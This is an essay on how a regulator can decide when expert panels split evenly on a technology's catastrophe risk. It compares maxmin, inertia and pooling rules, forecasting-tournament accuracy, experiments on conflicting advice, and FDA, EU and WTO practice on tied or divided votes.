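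Together these axioms imply maxmin expected utility. Suppose L = 5. All ten experts think proceeding is at least as good as losing 0.2 for certain, so she must too. But the pessimists would rather take any smaller sure loss, such as 0.19, than proceed. The experts are then not unanimous, so she must take the sure loss. Proceeding is therefore worth exactly −0.2 to her, which is its lowest expected value. The same argument determines the value of every other act.

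This derivation defends maxmin better than pessimism alone does. A minister who follows the unanimity rule can justify her decision to anyone who trusts at least one of the experts. When the experts disagree, she loses that justification, and under the caution axiom she must fall back on an outcome nobody disputes. The argument is weaker when no such outcome exists.

The economist Truman Bewley, who gave the unanimity rule its modern form, supplemented it with inertia, which means keeping the status quo unless every expert agrees that a change would be better. Caution and inertia lead to the same choice when the status quo is the certain option, as in the running example, but they diverge when the status quo is risky. The next table keeps L at 19.

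| Situation | Inertia | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| The technology is not in use, and holding back is worth 0 | Hold back | Hold back |
| The technology is already in use, and withdrawing it is worth 0 | Keep using it | Withdraw it |
| The technology is not in use, and the optimists think that doing without it is worth −4 | Hold back | Proceed |

The technology in the last row might be a vaccine. The optimists think it is safe and expect a severe epidemic without it, while the pessimists think it is dangerous and expect no epidemic. Holding back has a worst value of −4 and proceeding has a worst value of −3, so a cautious decision-maker approves the vaccine. A decision-maker who follows inertia does not approve it, because the pessimists disagree.

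Inertia is attractive when changing course is expensive or when people have planned around existing arrangements. Its drawback for dangerous technologies is that the decision depends on whether the product or the warning came first. A company that launched a product before experts had assessed it could keep selling it as long as one credible expert defended it. Caution treats old and new risks alike, but it requires the regulator to examine the dangers of doing nothing as closely as those of the technology.

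### When every model may be wrong

All these rules assume that at least one of the admitted figures is roughly right. But the experts may have overlooked the same thing. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, distinguish structured models, which have some scientific basis, from unstructured ones, which are merely other probabilities that might be true. Their decision-maker considers both kinds, but penalises an unstructured model according to its distance from the nearest structured one. Applied to the running example, their rule makes the value of proceeding

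V = the lowest value, over every p, of 1 − p(1 + L) + λ × D(p).

D(p) is the distance from p to the nearer of the experts' two figures. A standard measure of the distance from p to an expert's figure q is the relative entropy, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero when p equals q. If she greatly distrusts the experts' models, she uses a small λ, which puts only a small penalty on probabilities far from their figures. If λ is infinite, she considers only the experts' figures, and the rule becomes maxmin.

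When L = 3, both camps favour proceeding. With λ = 10, the least favourable probability is about 27%. Proceeding has an expected value of −0.09 at that probability, and the penalty adds 0.15, for a total of 0.06, so she proceeds. With λ = 5, the least favourable probability is about 36%. The expected value is then −0.43 and the penalty adds 0.33, for a total of about −0.10, so she holds back even though all ten experts' figures favour proceeding. She proceeds only when λ is above about 7.1.

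Overruling a unanimous panel may be right if its members all learned from the same limited data. But λ is hard to choose, and the calculation here is one-sided because it treats the value of holding back as known. If the experts have also overlooked some danger in doing without the technology, then distrusting their models is a reason to doubt holding back too.

In *Decision-making under model misspecification* (2026), Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues applied this approach to climate policy, where every option is uncertain. They combined five economic models of emission cuts with two accounts of climate damage to get ten structured models. They then compared carbon budgets (the total carbon dioxide the world may emit by a given date) ranging from 750 to 2,000 billion tonnes. Because sensible values of λ depend on the scale of the outcomes, they reported results for a wide range of values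 rather than defending one.

Greater distrust of the models led to smaller carbon budgets than maxmin did, and strong distrust led to net-zero emissions by 2050. The main reason was that uncertainty about climate damage grows rapidly with warming. When Ghirri and colleagues replaced the uncertain damage estimates with single best estimates, the recommended policy became noticeably less strict.

In their comparison, maxmin recommended a looser target than a plain average of the ten models did, which shows that it is not always the more environmentally cautious rule. One of the economic models, AIM, projected much higher costs for cutting emissions than the others, so the worst case under a strict target was an expensive transition rather than a hotter climate.

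### Learning and changing one's mind

Someone who keeps several probabilities can make plans that she knows she will want to abandon. Bastianello and colleagues give an example with three possibilities for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. All the experts agree that the chance of a low response is one in three. They have no information about how the other two-thirds divides between medium and high. A government must choose between two policies:

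| Policy | Low response | Medium response | High response | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 |
| G | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |

Under maxmin the government prefers G today, because G pays off in two-thirds of cases whatever the division. Suppose it will learn tomorrow whether the response is high. If the response is high, the two policies are equally good. If it is not, the chance of a low response could be anything from one-third to 1. The lowest expected value is then 3.3 for F and 0 for G, so the government prefers F. It therefore chooses G today even though it knows that tomorrow it will either prefer F or be indifferent.

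The government would also refuse free information. Deciding today guarantees it an expected value of 6.7. If it waits for the information and then follows its new preference, it will in effect have chosen F, which guarantees only 3.3. By its own standard, it should pay to avoid the information. Someone who maximizes expected value never has reason to refuse free information that affects only her own choice.

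This does not happen in every case. Suppose L = 5 and the earlier safety test, which a disastrous technology passes 45% of the time, is free. Without the test, a follower of maxmin holds back. Proceeding only after a pass is worth 0.997 by the optimists' assessment and 0.35 by the pessimists', so she is glad to have the test. Information causes trouble when a rule protects her from ambiguity only while she considers all the possibilities together, and the information removes one of them.

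Bastianello and colleagues restore consistency by adding imaginary experts to the panel. Each one combines one real expert's view of what the government is likely to learn with another's view of what that information would mean. With the enlarged panel, the government chooses F from the start and has no reason to change its mind. But one of the new experts is certain that the response will be low, although every real expert put the chance at one-third. The government also comes to prefer a policy that yields 10 only if the response is low over policy G, although every real expert considers G twice as good. I find this harder to accept than the inconsistency. A government that can publicly commit itself to a plan, and to a date for reviewing it, can avoid some of the inconsistency without inventing experts.

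She may also never learn which expert to trust. In an example from Halpern and Leung, a delivery robot has dropped 1,000 cupcakes and broken either one or ten of them. If it keeps both hypotheses and only updates each one separately, it still treats them as equally serious possibilities after learning that the first 990 cupcakes are intact. Halpern and Leung instead give each hypothesis a credibility weight between 0 and 1, based on how well it predicted the evidence, and multiply the expected regret under that hypothesis by the weight.

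Suppose the camps' figures apply separately to every factory that uses the technology, and ten factories abroad run without a disaster. The optimists gave this a 99% chance and the pessimists gave it about 11%, so the pessimists' weight falls to 0.11. At L = 19, the largest weighted regret of opening a factory is then about 0.41, against about 1 for holding back, so she opens it. Someone who used maxmin with both figures unweighted would still hold back after a thousand safe factories. Halpern and Leung warn that their method is suitable only if the process behind the observations is stable, so a record of safe factories would be little evidence about the safety of a new and more powerful version of the technology.

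### Deciding whose figures to admit

The rules that use extreme values are also sensitive to who is on the panel. With L at 3, all ten experts' figures favour proceeding. If an eleventh expert joins and puts the chance of disaster at 40%, the lowest expected value of proceeding is −0.6, so someone using maxmin holds back. Someone using minimax regret still proceeds, but would hold back if the newcomer said 50%. With the newcomer at 40%, the linear pool is about 13%, well below the threshold of 25%. An interested party could therefore change a maxmin decision by finding one credentialed expert with an extreme opinion. The AIM model had a similar but unintended effect on the carbon budget.

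A limit on each expert's influence reduces this problem. If the decision-maker considers every weighting in which no expert has more than twice an equal share, the newcomer's weight cannot exceed 2/11. Proceeding then has a value of 0.055 under the least favourable weighting, so she goes ahead. But she has to justify the limit, and an organised group could still send several extreme experts.

When data are plentiful, she can use them to decide which probabilities to admit. In *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021) study a manager who must decide when to replace buses and has records of their mileage. He admits every mileage distribution that the records do not rule out at a chosen level of confidence. A higher level admits more distributions and makes him more cautious. Blesch and Eisenhauer choose the level by calculating how well the resulting decisions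 would perform under every possible distribution, including those under which caution is unnecessary.

A regulator facing a disaster that has never happened has no such records. She can still set criteria for who counts as a credible expert before she sees anyone's figure, such as a published model and relevant experience, and apply them to both camps. If she looks at the figures first, she can get almost any decision from maxmin by accepting or rejecting one more pessimist.

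## Records and experiments: how the rules perform and how people react

Researchers can test a pooling rule on old questions whose answers are now known. They combine the forecasts in several ways and check which result came closest to what happened. These tests mostly favour logarithmic pooling, but their questions are very unlike those about a possible catastrophe. Researchers can't score maxmin and minimax regret this way, because those rules produce a decision rather than a probability.

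### Which average has been more accurate

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does.

In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several methods of combining forecasts, using forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The logarithmic pool had a better Brier score than the linear pool or the median. Its score improved further when they raised the pooled odds to a power above 1, which moves the result away from 50%. *Aggregating forecasts* reports that the best power was between 1.161 and 3.921. In the running example, the lower value would turn the logarithmic pool of 1.56% into 0.8%, and the higher one into less than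 one in ten million.

The next table shows a larger test, based on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probabilities. Of these questions, 36% resolved as yes. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. Lower scores are again better.

| Method | Brier score, all forecasts equal | Brier score, newer forecasts count more | Log score, newer forecasts count more |
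|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Logarithmic pool, moved away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Logarithmic pool, moved away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Answering 36% every time | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.652 |

Logarithmic pooling again did slightly better than linear pooling. Giving newer forecasts more weight improved the linear pool by 0.016, twice as much as switching to the logarithmic pool did. If a regulator's experts gave their figures in different years, asking them all again might help more than changing the formula for combining them.

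The best method in the table moves the pool away from the share of questions that resolved as yes, which nobody knew beforehand. Still, its performance fits the earlier warning that moving the pool away from 50% can mislead when the event is rare. These methods used a power of about 1.73, which in the running example gives 0.08% when the logarithmic pool is moved away from 50%, and 3.5% when it is moved away from a starting probability of 0.5%. With L at 50, the threshold is about 2%, so the decision-maker would proceed on the first figure and hold back on the second.

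Other researchers have tried to work out why forecasters disagree, or whom to weight more. *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* treats disagreement beyond what different evidence would explain as noise. Its method had a better Brier score than simple averaging on forecasts from a four-year tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) used a statistical model to predict which forecasts would prove right and weighted them accordingly. This was more accurate than an average weighted by the forecasters' confidence. Both approaches need some way to tell good forecasts from bad ones, and a decision-maker with two equally credible camps may not have one.

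### Why a catastrophe is a different test

When all the forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the linear and logarithmic pools usually differ by no more than three percentage points. In the running example they differ by 8.5 points. The calculations on the Metaculus data also limited every forecast to between 1% and 99%, so they could not include a forecast as low as the optimists' 0.1%. A better test for an even split would use only questions on which forecasters disagreed widely, preferably because they used rival models.

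The Brier score also doesn't measure the loss from a bad decision. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 10.05% and a decision-maker believes the logarithmic pool's 1.56%. Her error raises her Brier score by 0.0072 on average, about the same as the difference between the two pools on Metaculus. But with L at 19, the same error leads her to proceed when she should hold back, for an expected loss of 1.01, slightly more than the technology's entire benefit.

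A method can also look good for a long time because the disaster has not happened yet. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* shows that each scoring rule has a matching way to pool forecasts, such as linear pooling for the Brier score and logarithmic pooling for the log score. If a client pays a forecaster according to the Brier score, and she pays her own experts by the same rule in proportion to their weights, linear pooling gives her the highest guaranteed profit of any way to merge their figures.

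In the running example, she can measure that profit by how far the merged figure beats the experts' average Brier score:

| Merged figure | Profit if there is no disaster | Profit if there is a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, 10.05% | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Logarithmic pool, 1.56% | +0.020 | −0.150 |

Each time nothing goes wrong, the logarithmic pool earns her twice as much. Over many questions this is a fair test, because the average will include the disasters. A single case may not reveal which method is more accurate.

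A decision-maker would need about 33 comparable technologies, none of which caused a disaster, to favour a risk estimate of 1.56% over one of 10.05% by 20 to 1. A regulator of medical devices might have that many, but someone deciding about the first technology of its kind has none. If her experts relied on rival models, the record of pooling rules on ordinary forecasts also provides little evidence about her case.

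### Whether a track record can break the tie

If one camp has forecast better in the past, the decision-maker may be able to give it more weight. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* cites a 2014 analysis by Mannes of 90 data sets, in which a selected group of forecasters did slightly better than the whole crowd. That analysis scored forecasters by their average absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. Someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance expects an error of 0.32 if she forecasts 20%, but only 0.20 if she forecasts zero. A regulator who chose advisers by this measure could end up with people who had learned to call unlikely disasters impossible.

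The most relevant evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity from artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, who have proven records in forecasting. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the forecasts with the outcomes.

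The specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports a statistically insignificant gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, far more than choosing between the groups would have.

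The institute also checked whether people who did better on the near-term questions gave higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero and not statistically significant. A decision-maker who consulted the most accurate forecasters to break the tie would have found them divided too. This does not show that both sides are equally likely to be right about those risks. With 169 people, the institute could easily have missed a true correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, and 38 questions are not many.

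The kind of question matters as well as the number of questions. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule of forecasting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. In the running example, even if the pessimists are right, there is an 80% chance that the technology causes no disaster. In that case, the optimists would have a Brier score of almost zero, against 0.04 for the pessimists. A track record based on a few possible disasters therefore usually favours whoever predicted that nothing would happen, even if they badly underestimated the risk.

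AI improved faster than both groups expected. The table gives the average probabilities they had assigned to the results that occurred. The first three rows are standard tests of language models in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
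| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four pieces of evidence together favour the domain experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by perhaps 2.5 to 1. This estimate counts them as a single piece of evidence, because one mistake about how quickly language models would improve could explain all four. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1.

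The domain experts may also simply expect technology to advance quickly, which would have made them look insightful about AI and too optimistic about climate technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

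Even if one camp clearly forecast AI progress better, that alone would be little evidence about danger, because someone can expect very capable systems soon and think they will be easy to control, or expect them late and think they will be lethal. If the pessimists expect a disaster mainly because they think AI will improve too fast for safety measures to keep up, the test results are evidence for part of their argument. If both camps expect the same rate of progress and disagree about whether anyone can control the systems, the results give no reason to prefer either.

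The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, and the results may show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years view the long-term risks differently. A minister who has to decide before then won't have that evidence.

### How people react to disagreement itself

Experimenters have also studied what people do when their advisers disagree. They usually compare conflict, as in the running example, with imprecision, which would arise if all ten experts said "somewhere between 0.1% and 20%." Maxmin treats these cases alike, because the least favourable probability is 20% in both.

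In three studies reported in *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) found that people generally preferred advisers who were vague but agreed over advisers who were precise but contradicted each other, even when the two sets of messages carried equivalent information. Participants also found the conflicting sources less credible. They were students judging verbal statements, according to Gajdos and Vergnaud in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*. When the outcome was bad, their preferences were almost evenly divided, so these studies are weak evidence that people would especially dislike conflict about a disaster.

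The preference for imprecise over conflicting advice may also depend on seeing the two side by side. *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023) describes a design in which people can take $5 for certain or gamble on winning up to $120. In one version of the gamble, one source puts the chance of winning at 25% and another at 75%, while in a second version the chance is given as a range from 25% to 75%. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports that when people chose between a small certain amount and a larger uncertain one, their choices did not depend on whether the uncertainty came from conflict or imprecision. When they chose between two otherwise identical gambles, they overwhelmingly avoided the one with conflict.

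A regulator who must either approve a technology or hold it back is making the first kind of choice. She might make the second kind if she had to choose between a technology with a divided panel and one with a vague panel. If both panels' estimates cover the same range, rejecting the technology with the divided panel only because its experts contradict each other would be hard to justify, because it would in effect penalise experts for giving precise answers.

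One cause of the aversion seems to be that people trust advisers less when the advisers disagree with each other. *Decision making under conflictive uncertainty*, a thesis with four experiments, found that the aversion weakened or disappeared when the sources were prevented from losing credibility. Lower trust is sometimes reasonable, since a tie can be evidence that the experts are less accurate than their reputation suggests. But disagreement is much weaker evidence of incompetence if the question is hard and everyone expected the experts to disagree.

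### Insurers and students

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 people in American insurance companies, about two-thirds of them actuaries, what they would charge to insure a home against a $100,000 loss. Each person saw one scenario for fire, one for flood and one for hurricane. In each scenario, two modelling firms either agreed that the annual chance of the loss was 1%, agreed only that it was between 0.5% and 2%, or disagreed, with one saying 0.5% and the other 2%. The prices were hypothetical and excluded administrative costs.

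| One-year premium | Agreed 1% | Agreed range | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean, fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Geometric mean, flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Geometric mean, hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| Geometric mean, all hazards | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |
| Median, all hazards | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,925 |

On average, the insurers charged 25% more when the firms agreed only on a range and 30% more when they disagreed. The 4.5% difference between those two cases was not statistically significant (p = 0.45). For fire, the insurers charged 8.3% less when the firms disagreed than when they agreed only on a range, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). For flood and hurricane, they charged more when the firms disagreed, but the difference was not significant.

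Cabantous and colleagues interpret the higher premiums as aversion to ambiguity, but part of the increase could be ordinary averaging. They chose 1% as the known risk because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%. The arithmetic mean is 1.25%, so an insurer who used linear pooling and had no dislike of ambiguity would also charge 25% more. They tried to allow for this by subtracting the average expected loss from each premium, but they put the expected loss under conflict at $1,125 instead of $1,250. They reported an average excess of $632 for the known risk and $948 under conflict. Correcting the error lowers the second figure to $823 and narrows the gap from $316 to $191.

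When the firms disagreed, the insurers' median price was $1,925, close to the $2,000 that the higher estimate implies. This is roughly the price that follows from maxmin, although the median does not show how any one insurer reached its price.

An insurer may have good reason to charge more than the average of the two estimates implies. Suppose it covers 1,000 homes against fire at $1,250 each, for $1.25 million in premiums. It should expect 5 claims and a $750,000 gain if the lower estimate is right, or 20 claims and a $750,000 loss if the higher one is. If the chance of a fire were known to be 1.25% and fires were independent, the standard deviation of its result would be only about $350,000. Selling more policies averages out the luck of individual fires, but a mistake about the probability affects every policy at once. A regulator who approves many products based on one disputed model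 has the same problem.

The insurers' opinion of the modelling firms depended on the hazard. For fire, all of the insurers considered the firms competent when the firms agreed on 1%, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. For hurricanes, the figures were 66% and 69%. More than half of the insurers who saw two hurricane models give the same precise figure thought something was unusual. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires and much less on hurricanes, so they were probably right to find disagreement about fires more suspicious.

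Two experiments with students produced a less cautious reaction to conflict. In one, 61 engineering students in Paris considered a hypothetical loss of €1,000. On average, they would accept a certain loss of €146 to avoid a known 10% chance of losing the money, and €221 when two experts agreed only that the chance was between 0% and 20%. But when one expert was confident the chance was 0% and the other was confident it was 20%, the students would accept a loss of only €102. They treated that disagreement like a known risk of about 6%, below the two estimates' average of 10%.

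The researchers think this happened because people give extra weight to an expert who sounds certain, and here the expert who said 0% was certain there was no danger. A similar experiment in Rotterdam, with 61 usable participants, gave a weaker result. Students there treated the same disagreement much like a known 10% risk, but again considered it less bad than the agreed range. In the insurance study, neither firm ruled out the loss, which may be one reason the insurers reacted differently.

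When experts are evenly split, a confident optimist who puts the risk at 0.1%, which is close to "no danger," could pull a decision-maker's estimate down without offering any more evidence. Certainty deserves extra weight when it comes from knowing more, such as when the optimists have tested a safeguard that the pessimists have only read about.

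## What institutions do when their experts divide

Officials seldom choose their own rule for an even split because, in most regulated fields, the law already assigns the burden of proof. The side with that burden loses if the evidence is equally strong on both sides. Civil courts break ties the same way, so a claimant loses if their case is only as strong as the defendant's.

When half the experts put the chance of disaster at 0.1% and the other half at 20%, their assessments do not show whether it is above or below 1%. A law that requires the developer to show that the chance is below 1% therefore keeps the technology off the market, while a law that allows every technology unless the regulator shows that the chance is above 1% lets it go on sale. Officials can apply either law without deciding which camp is right. But neither law adjusts to the size of the loss, L, so a default that suits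 one technology may be badly wrong for the next.

Philosophers who defend precaution usually place the burden of proof on the developer. Legislators are less consistent, and the burden can shift once a product is on sale.

### Tied votes on new drugs

American law bars a company from selling a new drug until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Before it decides, the agency can ask an advisory committee to vote on the evidence. Most members are outside medical and scientific experts, and some represent patients, consumers or industry. The vote doesn't bind the agency, so after a tie the company still has to convince the FDA's staff.

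*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compares votes recorded in the minutes of 409 drug committee meetings, held from 2010 to 2021, with what the FDA had done by November 2022. The agency's action matched the majority in 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. Five other votes were tied, four on new drugs and one on a new use for an existing drug. The FDA approved four of the five.

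In those two kinds of vote, the FDA approved 96% of the products that won a majority and 28% of those that lost. If it treated ties like defeats, it would approve at least four out of five tied products only about 2.5% of the time. If it treated them like victories, it would approve four or fewer about 20% of the time. This suggests that a tie is closer to a "yes" than to a "no", but five cases are very few. An approval also does not always mean that the FDA decided in the company's favour at the time of the tie. Among the new drugs that it eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, by which time a company may have new trial results.

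The length of the follow-up even changes which party looks more cautious:

| Votes on new drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 (15%) | 5 of 147 (3%) |
| Committee against, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

After one year, the FDA was stricter than its advisers in 22 cases and more lenient in 8. By the end of the study, it was stricter in 5 and more lenient in 20. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), an earlier study covering 2008 to 2015, followed each drug for only a year and found that when the FDA and its committees disagreed, the FDA was less likely to approve a product. An agency that responds to doubt by waiting for more evidence would produce both results.

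Eight drugs went before an FDA advisory committee twice. The committees voted against six of them the first time and for them the second, and the FDA approved all eight. But the agency seldom asks its advisers to review a drug again, so most committees that voted against a drug had no chance to judge the later evidence.

Near-ties are more common than ties, and the FDA follows them less reliably. Zhang and colleagues found that whether the agency disagreed with a committee depended partly on how united the committee was. In July 2019 the FDA approved selinexor, a drug for a blood cancer, although its advisers had voted 8–5 to wait for the results of a trial (MedCity News, *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided*, 2019). One critic, quoted in RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*, objected that 8.9% of patients in an earlier trial had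 died of side effects attributed to the drug. In 2018 a committee backed another drug, volanesorsen, by 12–8, but by late 2022 the FDA had still not approved it.

I don't think it is arbitrary for the FDA to overrule a committee whose majority is only three or four votes. A lead that small is weak evidence unless each adviser is very reliable, and the FDA's reviewers have read the whole application.

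The wording of the question put to a committee can shift the burden of proof even when the law stays the same. The FDA asked the selinexor committee whether approval should be delayed, but it asks other committees whether the evidence supports approval. If 14 advisers split 7–7 and "yes" needs a majority, the committee doesn't recommend delay when asked the first question, but it also doesn't find support for approval when asked the second. Daval and colleagues found that the wording varied substantially and think it may influence votes. A yes-or-no vote may also hide how unsure the advisers are. That concern prompted *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, a study of how cancer specialists explained their votes.

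The agency also has some influence over whether a split appears. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, examined 88 meetings, three of which ended in ties. Half of the voters were temporary members who had joined for that meeting. In 18 meetings, the FDA's decision matched the recommendation of either the temporary or the permanent members, but not both, so a different mix of members could have produced a different vote. The high rate of agreement between the FDA and its committees therefore doesn't prove that committees sway the agency. As Daval and colleagues point out, advisers may predict what the FDA will do, or the FDA may assemble a committee that favours the decision it wants.

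### European votes that produce "no opinion"

In the European Union, governments cast the divided votes on genetically modified crops. Scientists at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) first assess a crop, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a decision. Representatives of the member states then vote on the draft in a standing committee and, if neither side wins a qualified majority, again in an appeal committee. Since November 2014, a qualified majority has required at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If neither side reaches that threshold, the official result is "no opinion".

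This is normally rare. The European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) counts 82 such results among 1,946 standing committee votes in 2012, or about 4%. But for genetically modified crops it had been the result of every vote since a new regulation took effect in the early 2000s. The Commission's figures for crops that farmers would grow in Europe show how much the label covers:

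| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MON810 maize, 1998 | 10 | 1 | 4 | Majority in favour |
| Amflora potato, 2007 | 10 | 11 | 6 | No opinion |
| Maize 1507 and Bt11, 2009 | 6 | 12 | 7 | No opinion |
| Maize 1507, 2014 (informal) | 5 | 19 | 4 | No opinion |

Only the vote on the potato was close to even. In 2014, almost four times as many governments opposed maize 1507 as supported it, and the result was still "no opinion".

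The scientific advice was much less divided than the votes. According to the European Commission, EFSA considered the products safe, and most of the governments' objections were not scientific. The Commission was defending its own approvals when it wrote this, but governments can accept EFSA's view of the risk and still disagree about whether their citizens should bear it.

Until 2011, the Commission had to adopt its draft after a "no opinion" vote. Under the current rules, it "may" do so. It must still decide within a reasonable time, because genetically modified crops cannot be marketed without authorisation and applicants are entitled to an answer. For food and animal feed, it has granted authorisation. In one batch, described in EU Reporter's *Commission authorizes ten genetically modified crops for use as food*, the Commission cited a legal duty when it approved seven new crops and renewed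 three others after the member states had failed to agree. The European Parliament disputes that duty. After another "no opinion" vote in July 2023, it argued that the Commission could refuse authorisation under existing law, according to a document published by the European Commission (2023).

The European Commission must decide, but it does not have to approve. It breaks the tie by following the European Food Safety Authority's assessment, because it has found no way to justify an EU-wide ban on a product that its own scientists consider safe.

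For crops grown in Europe, the practical default has been the reverse. Member states voted on maize 1507 in 2009 and again in 2014, and in April 2015 MON810 was still the only modified crop that farmers were allowed to grow. CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* reports that maize 1507 was heading to the appeal committee after two more votes without a majority. The Commission was formally required to decide, but while it delayed, farmers could not grow the crop.

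In 2015 the EU let each member state restrict the cultivation of genetically modified crops on its own territory for reasons other than health and environmental risk. This resembles partial deployment, except that national politics determines the share instead of a calculation of regret. The rule settles disagreements about values fairly well, but it would do little for a government that feared a plant that could spread across borders, because it leaves that kind of risk to the EU-wide assessment.

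### Glyphosate

The EU first approved the weedkiller glyphosate in 2002, so its opponents were trying to remove a product farmers already used. In November 2022, member states did not reach a qualified majority on extending its approval for a year while the scientific assessment continued, and the Commission extended it anyway (Agence Europe, *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year*).

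This is the inertia rule in practice, and it gives a manufacturer little reason to hurry. The EU's General Court ruled in November 2025 that such routine extensions were unlawful, according to Aurelia Stiftung, the German foundation that brought the case. The foundation reports that the Commission may extend an approval only in justified exceptional cases and must check whether manufacturers caused the delay by submitting late or incomplete data.

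EU member states voted on a full renewal of glyphosate's approval in October 2023 and again in November. Eight or more states voted in favour, and Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against. Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023) lists Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands among those that abstained. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population, so their abstentions put the required 65% out of reach. Few governments wanted a ban and several large ones preferred not to vote for renewal, so the deadlock was not between two equal camps.

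The Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years instead of the usual fifteen. According to its own account, reprinted in EUbusiness' *Renewal of the approval of glyphosate* (2023), it also prohibited spraying it on crops to time the harvest, set limits on five impurities and reserved the right to reopen the case if new evidence appeared. Each member state still decides which glyphosate products to allow and may restrict their use.

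The scientific agencies also disagreed. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) concluded that the evidence did not justify classifying it as a carcinogen, and EFSA found no critical concern that would prevent renewal. A common explanation is that IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators ask whether it does so at the doses people receive. This accounts for a difference between IARC and EFSA, but EFSA notes that ECHA also judged the hazard without considering exposure. IARC and ECHA therefore gave different answers to much the same question.

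The Commission followed ECHA and EFSA, and added that most major regulators elsewhere agreed with them. A count of agencies would therefore show an uneven split, though the regulators may have relied on the same studies and on each other.

Once the Commission had renewed glyphosate's approval, the burden of proof fell on opponents. Antidote Europe, a campaign group, asked the Commission to review the decision, citing IARC's classification and the precautionary principle, which is part of EU pesticide law. European Law Blog's *A Toxic Relationship* explains that anyone who requests such a review must raise substantial doubts about the official assessment. The Commission replied that IARC's classification alone was not enough, and in 2026 the General Court rejected the group's challenge. The court would not consider evidence missing from the original request, so its judgment does not settle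 whether glyphosate causes cancer.

### When a government may follow the minority

Trade law governs whether a government may side with the more pessimistic experts. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must base food safety measures on a risk assessment. The European Communities, as the EU was then known in trade law, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada filed complaints at the WTO.

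In its 1998 ruling on the European ban on hormone-treated beef, the WTO Appellate Body held that a risk assessment need not reach a single conclusion or follow the majority of scientists. It said that a "roughly equal balance of scientific opinion" can itself be a form of scientific uncertainty. Most governments act on mainstream opinion, it said, but a responsible government may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources", especially if the danger is life-threatening and seems imminent. It also ruled that the complaining countries had to make the initial case against the ban, and that a government need not show that a risk exceeds some minimum size.

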